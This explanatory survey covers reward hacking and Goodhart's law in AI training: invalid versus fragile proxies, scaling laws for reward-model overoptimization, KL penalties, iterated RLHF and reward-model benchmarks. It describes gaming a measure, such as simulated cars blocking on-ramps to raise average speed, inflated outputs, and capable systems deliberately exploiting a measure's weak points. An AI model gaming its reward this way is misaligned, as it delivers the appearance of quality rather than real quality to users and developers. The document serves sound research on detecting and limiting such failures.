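# Telling invalid proxies apart from proxies that break only under optimization pressure

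## Two ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, called the target. Doctors treat blood pressure as a proxy for the risk of heart disease. Developers of AI systems depend on proxies at nearly every stage of their work because they cannot measure helpfulness or honesty directly.

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers, and its score for a new answer stands in for how much people would prefer that answer. A benchmark score measures performance on a fixed set of questions or tasks and stands in for a general ability such as mathematical reasoning. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and its output stands in for a property that may not show in the model's output, such as whether a statement is false. Human ratings stand in for the real quality of an answer, including the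 parts the rater lacked the time or expertise to check.

A proxy can fail because it never tracked its target well, or because it stopped tracking the target once somebody started training or selecting for a high score. Initial validity is how well the proxy tracks the target before any such training or selection. Researchers measure it by comparing the proxy's scores on ordinary outputs (the reference distribution) with gold labels, which are judgments of the target that they trust more and usually pay more for. Optimization pressure is how hard the training or selection pushes toward high proxy scores. The simplest way to apply it to a language model is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers to the same question, scoring them all with the proxy and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger n applies more pressure. Training also applies pressure, by changing the model itself,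 and researchers call the model being trained the policy.

### A definition built on correlation

Reward hacking loosely means getting a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why a precise definition is hard to write. Suppose the true reward is R and somebody optimizes −R. The true reward falls, but it would be odd to call this hacking, since −R was never a reasonable stand-in for R. A definition therefore has to specify what counts as a proxy and how low the true reward must go before the result counts as a hack.

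Laidlaw and colleagues settle both matters with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that exists before optimization. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is greater than zero, across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Here r is the usual correlation coefficient, which is the average product of the two rewards after each is standardized by subtracting its mean under the base policy and dividing by its standard deviation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

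One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under a base policy modeled on human driving. But autonomous cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands). It also fell in four other environments, each with a proxy that correlated with the true reward at the start. For example, it fell from −72.6 to −599.0 (also in thousands) in a simulator of insulin dosing, and from 16.37 to 9.16 in a language-model experiment.

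The definition separates the two failures with two measurements. The correlation r, which researchers measure on the base policy's behavior, shows whether the proxy is valid initially. The change in true reward after optimization shows the effect of optimization pressure. The reward −R has a correlation of −1, so it is invalid from the start and optimizing it doesn't count as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a fix from the definition, which is to penalize departures from the base policy.

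However, even a measure with a correlation of 0.05 counts as a proxy under this definition, and few developers would call it valid. The definition also compares the final true reward with its starting value, so a policy whose true reward rises and then loses most of that gain has not hacked the reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses the peak as the threshold instead, so any decline past it counts. The same curve can therefore be reward hacking under one definition but not the other.

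### The four combinations

Initial validity and robustness under pressure can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

A proxy can be valid and robust even if every score it gives is wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks answers exactly as the true reward would, so best-of-n picks the same answer with either one, however large n gets.

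Average speed in the traffic simulator is a *valid but fragile* proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how such proxies usually fail in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimization later pushes the policy toward kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

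A proxy can be *invalid and robust*, because if it has no relation to the target, optimization pressure has no relation to break. Random scores are the extreme case, since choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is then the same as choosing one at random. Some real reward models come close to this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on guessing.

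A proxy can be both invalid and fragile. An example is a grader that counts words on a task where length is unrelated to quality. Light selection on its scores does no harm, but heavy selection fills the output with answers too long for anyone to finish reading.

Khalaf and colleagues derive a related classification mathematically. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the average true reward in best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

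A short calculation shows where initial validity enters. Let u be the percentile of an answer's proxy score among ordinary answers, running from 0 to 1, and let T(u) be the average target value at that percentile. A single draw lands anywhere on the scale with equal probability. The better of two draws lands at u with density 2u, so going from one draw to two changes the expected target by

∫ (2u − 1) T(u) du = 2 Cov(u, T).

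The first step of selection helps exactly when the proxy's ranking correlates positively with the target on ordinary outputs. Initial validity therefore determines whether the curve first rises or falls. Its later course depends on the outputs ranked at the very top, and ordinary outputs include few of these. If the curve falls and then rises, a validity check on ordinary outputs would reject a proxy that helps under heavy selection.

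A rising score alone is not enough to tell whether a proxy was invalid from the start or broke only under optimization. Wahi reports a production system in which editing the prompt to use vocabulary the judge favored raised the judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects did not change. The judge may have rewarded vocabulary all along, or the vocabulary may have accompanied good explanations until the prompt was edited to copy it. Deciding between these would require gold labels for the explanations written before the edit. Where proxy and target share a scale, Wahi suggests measuring the gap between them in the base system, then separately measuring how much the gap grows under optimization.

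### Two graders

Checking a proxy on ordinary outputs can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose the quality of a model's answers, measured in standard deviations, follows a normal distribution with an average of zero. Grader A reports the true quality plus independent random noise of equal variance. Grader B reports the true quality exactly for all but one answer in 1,000. Those rare answers are worthless, with a quality of −3, but Grader B gives them the top score.

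The calculation uses the expected highest value among n draws from a bell curve. This value is 1.5388 for ten draws, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and about 3.24 for 1,000 draws.

Quality and noise each contribute a variance of 1 to Grader A's scores, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.414. The highest of ten scores averages 1.414 × 1.539 ≈ 2.18. Because quality contributes half the variance, it makes up half of that score on average, so the chosen answer has an expected quality of about 1.09. With 1,000 draws, the top score averages about 4.58 and the expected quality is about 2.29.

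Grader B picks the truly best answer if none of the n draws is worthless, and a worthless answer otherwise. The chance that none is worthless is 0.999 to the power n. The expected quality is therefore 0.990 × 1.539 − 0.010 × 3 ≈ 1.49 for ten draws and 0.368 × 3.24 − 0.632 × 3 ≈ −0.70 for 1,000 draws.

| Answers drawn | Quality of the pick, Grader A | Quality of the pick, Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
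| 10 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.70 |

Grader B's results peak at about 2.01, near 70 draws, and drop below Grader A's at around 150.

Suppose a developer compares the graders beforehand on 1,000 ordinary pairs of answers, measuring how often each one prefers the better answer. Grader A gets about 75% of the pairs right. Grader B gets about 99.8%, because the 2,000 answers contain only about two of its errors. In roughly one such check out of seven, they would contain none. The developer picks Grader B, which is the right choice for best-of-10 but a very bad one for best-of-1,000. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation on a reference distribution is limited evidence, and that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide.

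El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out the mathematics behind such reversals. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and show that the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring options depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top options fades extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation at the top can turn negative, and further selection does harm. As a rough rule for thick-tailed errors, they suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 should not be used to select fewer than the top 14% of options, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

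Their main results assume that errors are independent of quality. Grader B violates that assumption in the worst way, since all its errors fall on worthless answers. Best-of-n is milder than training because it leaves the share of worthless answers in the pool at one in 1,000. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so, as Wahi notes, an error that is rare in the base model can become common in the trained one.

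### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The usual name for what happens with Grader B is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the number people aim for, in other words the proxy.)

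The law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high measure also selects for error, and the winner turns out worse than its score. This happens with Grader A and with drafting a basketball team on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is mostly a problem of initial validity, because the noise is there before anyone selects and lowers the measure's correlation with the goal on ordinary outputs. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and noise are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of real quality. For Grader A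 that fraction is one half. It is never negative, so with this kind of noise, optimization improves quality less than the score suggests but does no harm on average. The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The objection seems fair, since the relationship between Grader A's score and quality doesn't collapse under optimization.

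Extremal Goodhart is a failure under optimization pressure. Selection moves into a region where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds, either because the proxy was a simplification that fitted only the ordinary range or because the world works differently at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for reward models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favor length and keeps favoring it past the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change in behavior is sharp.

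Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Suppose length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer then makes it longer but no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which improves the numbers without anyone having learned anything.

Causal Goodhart has features of both failures. In one sense the fault exists before optimization, because length never produced quality. But length did correlate with quality on ordinary outputs, so the standard check against gold labels before optimization would have passed it. Only an intervention exposes the fault, though it can be very small. A researcher can pad a few dozen answers with empty sentences and see whether the gold labels improve, without any training or large-scale selection.

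Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The proxy again fails under pressure, but the pressure comes from the people or systems being measured, who can deliberately look for the measure's weak points. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture this variant because they judged their models too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their findings might not hold for models capable of them.

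### Construct validity

All of this assumes that there is a gold label to check against. Psychologists long ago faced cases where there is none. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can later check whether the test is useful by comparing the scores with job performance, but there is no such criterion for a trait like proneness to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described how to validate a test when no criterion is good enough to be decisive. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the underlying quality (the construct) that its users take it to measure, and the evidence for it comes from many partial checks.

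Their example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, so the investigator checks other correlations. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The investigator can drop the ambition theory, which predicted correlations with class and aims.

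A proxy can come to replace the standard that was used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved much more consistent than that sense and fitted well with the theory of heat, so people no longer correct them by touch.

AI researchers have applied the concept of construct validity to benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and among those that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. Gold labels can also fail to measure the target. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward in their language-model experiment, and found that it could also be hacked under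 enough optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues point out that human labelers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A gold label is a better proxy than the one it checks, but it is still a proxy, so agreement between the two doesn't establish that either tracks the target.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The two failures need different repairs, and each repair does almost nothing for the other failure. If a grader's scores are unrelated to quality, a developer can limit the number of draws, stop training early or penalize the policy for drifting, but the best available result is still an average answer. With a noisy grader such as Grader A, half of every high score is luck whatever the value of n, and only a better measurement would change that. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training in rounds, with a new reward model fitted to fresh labels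 each time. In their analysis, which rests on simplifying assumptions, the fresh labels reduce the late decline in true quality but not the loss from plain noise.

The opposite mistake is to throw away a proxy that works. A developer who sees Grader B's −0.70 at 1,000 draws might well discard Grader B and switch to Grader A. But stopping at 70 draws with Grader B gives an average quality of 2.01, and Grader A needs about 270 draws to match that.

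## A reward model tested against a synthetic gold standard

The comparison of Grader A with Grader B worked only because the example fixed the true quality of every answer in advance. Developers of real reward models don't have this information, and paying people to judge answers at every level of optimization pressure would cost too much. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a large reward model, whose scores served as the gold standard. The model could score any number of answers cheaply, so they could track both the proxy score and the gold score as the pressure increased.

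### The experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow written instructions. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the answer the gold model scored higher as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They held out 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy therefore learned from the gold model's preferences, as an ordinary reward model learns from people's.

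They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and, separately, reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. They shifted both scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

Their measure of optimization pressure was the KL divergence, which describes how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. To calculate it, take the probability of an output under the optimized policy, divide by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average over the optimized policy's outputs. The result is in units called nats, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it depends on n alone. If u is again an answer's percentile by proxy score, the best of n draws has density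 nuⁿ⁻¹, against 1 for a single draw, so

KL = ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 0.19 nats for two draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

An overoptimization curve plots the proxy and gold scores against the amount of optimization pressure. In these experiments the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose, peaked and then fell. Overoptimization is the stage after the gold score peaks.

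One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With 100 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but cut the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score went back up to 0.55. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

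### Two formulas and a prediction

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the average gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Then

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. Both vary with the proxy and with the optimization method. The formulas came from fitting different curves to the data and have no theory behind them. The second formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

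Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score αd − βd² peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The score there is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is a gain of 0.625 standard deviations at d = 1.25, which corresponds to 1.56 nats, or about 12 draws. The gain falls to 0.46 at 100 draws and 0.07 at 1,000, and beyond about 1,400 the chosen answers are worse than a single random draw. Setting the slope of the reinforcement-learning formula to zero puts its peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

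The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. A good fit alone would be weaker evidence, because a formula with two free coefficients can fit a hump without capturing anything general. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had seen data only up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats, and the results followed the extrapolated curve. They also successfully extrapolated the reinforcement-learning formula from low to high KL, but this is weaker evidence because they had chosen that formula after seeing the high-KL data. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

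The hump has since appeared in different setups. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. Loosening the limit on KL first raised this score and then lowered it, and many runs with loose limits peaked after seeing only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the exact form of the erosion term is less certain than the hump.

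*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, the checklists a grader uses to award points. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### What the two coefficients measure

The two invented graders make the coefficients easier to interpret. The table divides the quality of the chosen answer by d, so a grader whose results follow a straight line has the same number in every row. The perfect grader's column shows the best that any proxy could do with these answers.

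| Answers drawn | Perfect grader | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.32 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.33 | 0.94 | −0.29 |

Grader A, the noisy one, loses about 30% of the possible gain at both ten and 1,000 draws, so in the formula it has a low α and a β of roughly zero. Grader B, which makes rare but severe errors, is nearly perfect at first but collapses as the number of draws grows, so it has a high α and a large β.

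Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients this way. A shortfall in gold score from the first step reflects noise in the proxy, so α mostly concerns initial validity. The proxy's own score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they measure the shortfall by comparing α with the slope of that growth. This works only because they first rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's labels. Doubling a reward model's scores would double the slope without changing any rankings.

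They attribute the later decline, and hence most of β, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Normally distributed noise never reverses the improvement, so something else must have made the gold score fall. The effect of proxy size fits this explanation. β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, and in the reinforcement-learning runs a single value of α fit every size, so larger proxies helped only by lowering β.

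However, the argument does not rule out thick-tailed noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show mathematically that such noise can also make the gold score fall, and this can happen without any change in the kind of answer. Best-of-n is also an awkward case for the explanation that answers leave the training data, because every candidate comes from the starting policy, as the proxy's training data did. The chosen answers are just rarer. The training comparisons hardly ever included answers like the winner of 60,000 draws, so "leaving the training data" here means moving into a part of it that has very few examples.

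Gao and colleagues expect a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, such as length, to look much like noise on these curves. A low α therefore shows that the proxy was weak from the start, but not why.

### Too few comparisons, and enough

Both kinds of failure occurred in the same experiment, depending on how much data the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues measured each proxy's loss, a penalty for wrong or underconfident predictions, on comparisons it had not seen. Guessing at random gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686, barely better. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score after optimization unchanged. Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

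With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, optimization raised the gold score very little. With more, the gold score rose and then fell. A gold score that stays flat from the first few draws suggests that the proxy was invalid, while a rise followed by a fall suggests that it was valid at first but broke under further optimization.

More data also helped with both problems, raising gold scores and reducing their decline, whereas most repairs address only one. The exact threshold may be specific to this setup. Larger proxies did not cross it noticeably earlier than smaller ones, but Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal results contradicted this.

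### Penalties and fresh labels

A common way to limit overoptimization is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached. A penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given divergence, it widened the gap between the two scores by raising only the proxy score. They caution that this result may be especially sensitive to their training settings.

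Early stopping is still useful to a developer who knows where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues describe conditions under which best-of-n has at most one turning point, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, relies on this to find the peak from answers with both proxy and gold scores. Without gold scores, a developer can't use HedgeTune, and a KL penalty by itself does not indicate where the peak is.

A penalty can fail more badly than this when the proxy's errors have a thick tail, the case that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines. Suppose the starting policy would produce a certain answer once in a trillion times, and a new policy produces it once in 1,000. This adds only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence. If the proxy wrongly gives that answer a score of 10,000, the average proxy score rises by 10, while 99.9% of the answers are unchanged. A policy can thus get an enormous proxy reward with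 a small KL divergence and be no better than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that other kinds of policy also score highly, so training may not produce one like this, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's answers after each round of training is a more direct repair for β. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a total gain of

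k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain is βd log k larger than with a single round, and the α term is unchanged. The unfamiliar answers are now in the training data, but a reward model fitted to the new labels is as noisy as the last one. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgments. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 70 million and 160 million, and a policy with 410 million, and collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions per round. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed roughly 200 nats, but after four rounds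 it stayed positive even at high KL.

One of their variants avoided the collapse even though it trained each reward model only on the latest round's labels, so the fourth model had no more data than the first. Newer labels therefore helped even without a larger dataset, as one would expect if unfamiliar answers had caused the decline. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked even better. Improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

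Wolf and colleagues' results fit less well with the assumption about adding distances, which describes a policy that continues each round from where the last one ended. When they trained that way, the policy overoptimized early and did not recover, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Fresh labels seem to be much better at preventing overoptimization than at reversing it.

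### How the breaking point depends on the data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect on α and β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published a rule for the gain itself in September 2026. If K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

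√min{K, log M}.

Their derivation treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and puts two ceilings on the gain, the lower of which applies. The budget sets the first, since a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its proxy is. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others. Even a policy that always found the best of those 2M answers would gain only about σ√(2 log 2M), which is roughly how far the highest of 2M normal draws lies above the average. The full version multiplies M by the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can reach this order of gain, even with noisy labels.

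The test of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's peak was the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. Growth in proportion to √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peaks across ten proxies of the smallest size, 98.9% for the middle size and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest size, growth in proportion to √M accounted for 80.3% of the variation, and growth in proportion to M for 57.1%.

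The evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxies, plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, practically the same as the square-root fit. With noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences differed from the noiseless ones, the square-root fit for those proxies fell to 95.1%, slightly below 95.4% for log M. The number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from two to 1,000 across the range, so prompt variety may account for some of the benefit. The curve is smooth from 600 comparisons upward, which makes a sharp threshold near 2,000 unlikely in this setup.

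The main consequence is that the point at which a proxy breaks depends on how much data it was trained on. In the theory, optimizing beyond about log M nats brings no further gain, and with a real proxy it risks a decline. Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so if the useful number of nats grows with log M, the useful number of draws grows in proportion to M. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable has √M where the ceiling has M, which would make the growth slower. Four times as many comparisons would therefore support between two and four times as many draws. The experiments support this only indirectly, because the fits are for the peak's height, not its position.

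The rule also implies that collecting more labels has limited benefit. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. With enough additional data, a proxy that breaks at 100 draws may hold up at 1,000, but the extra draws will add only a modest gain.

### How far to trust the gold model

All of these curves depend on a gold standard that is itself a model and can be wrong. On the riddle, the gold model scored the answer about potholes at 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, at 0.48, so the apparent recovery at 30,000 draws was partly a scoring error.

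Errors that the two models share are harder to find because they raise both scores together, leaving no gap on the plot. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies on the same GPT-3 architecture, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human labelers. The setup also can't measure the gap between what labelers choose and what people really want, because it treats the gold model's output as the truth.

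A recent study of creative writing shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. They used its labels to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others first wrote out their reasoning, and then trained policies with each kind. The gold judge rated the policies trained with verdict-only judges higher at their peaks in seven of eight matched settings. But when a different model compared stories from the peak policies in two of those settings, the policies trained with verdict-only judges won just 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

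The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, so it may have rewarded biases it shared with some of them. In one setting, 94% of the peak stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line. A human reader would probably have noticed this long before the gold score fell.

The horizontal axis, KL divergence, is also an imperfect measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behavior a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods. A developer who finds the gold score's peak with best-of-n can't assume that reinforcement learning will peak at the same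 KL. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score before that score declined.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula is an upper bound even for best-of-n alone. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at 1,000 draws. The formula is accurate when draws rarely repeat, as with a dozen long answers to an open question, so this problem doesn't affect the invented peak near 12 draws. For short factual answers, the same number of draws may apply much less pressure than the formula implies.

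Human ratings can replace the gold model for the start of the curve. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) took collections of texts that several people had rated and gradually gave more weight to the texts with high proxy scores. They prove that for small shifts the gain in human rating is approximately Ad + Bd², the same form as the best-of-n formula with B in place of −β. Both coefficients can be estimated before any optimization. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. This supports reading α as a measure of initial validity, and the two scores don't need a common scale. B depends on whether texts with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than average.

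In one test, the proxy was GPT-4o's scores for a set of summaries. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the summaries and predicted the gain on the other 70%. The gain averaged 0.068 points on the human rating scale, and the predictions were off by 0.012 on average, or 0.017 using A alone. However, they checked these forecasts mainly for shifts of up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-n with two draws can reach 0.19. Their method needs only human judgments to identify a proxy that is weak from the start, but the pressure at which a good proxy breaks is usually well outside the range they mainly checked.

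## Reward models with similar accuracy that train very different policies

Before using a reward model, developers usually check how often it picks the better answer in comparisons it was not trained on. This held-out accuracy measures initial validity, and it is easy to measure because the same comparisons can test every reward model. Recent experiments show that it predicts the results of light selection well, but predicts the results of training a policy on the scores much less well.

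### One benchmark, two uses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models with 1,865 prompts, most of which are unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six areas, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. These five areas are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The sixth covers questions with several equally good answers. For example, when a user asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer without strongly favoring one correct color.

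Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models select answers. They drew 16 answers per question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. Across seven sets of tasks, the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. The correlation is strong, but best-of-16 selection applies little optimization pressure, only about 1.8 nats of KL divergence. They also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice mattered less.

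They then trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before PPO, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The two result columns below come from different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
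|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones, built on Tulu | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, the benchmark score made no visible difference to training. The reward model with the lowest score, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with the highest, 68.5, produced a policy that scored 59.8. Across all 17 runs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between the two scores, but it falls to about 0.2 when one deliberately bad reward model is excluded. The correlation for best-of-16 stays near 0.9 with or without that model.

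The benchmark was more informative for low-scoring reward models. A reward model that scored 22.1, close to guessing, left the policy's score at 54.2, almost exactly where it started. One that scored 6.1, far worse than guessing, lowered the policy's score to 38.0. These two reward models behave much like the random scores and the reversed reward −R that helped to define a proxy.

### Why the drop points to distribution shift

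The reward models in the bottom row of the table, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results of all 17, yet training with them barely improved the policy. Differences in training data can't explain this, because one of them was trained on the same two collections of comparisons as a Tulu-based reward model. The Llama-based model scored 72.6 and the Tulu-based one 68.0, but the Llama-based model brought the policy only to 54.5, while the Tulu-based one brought it to 60.4. The two underlying models also share a base model and differ only in their later training.

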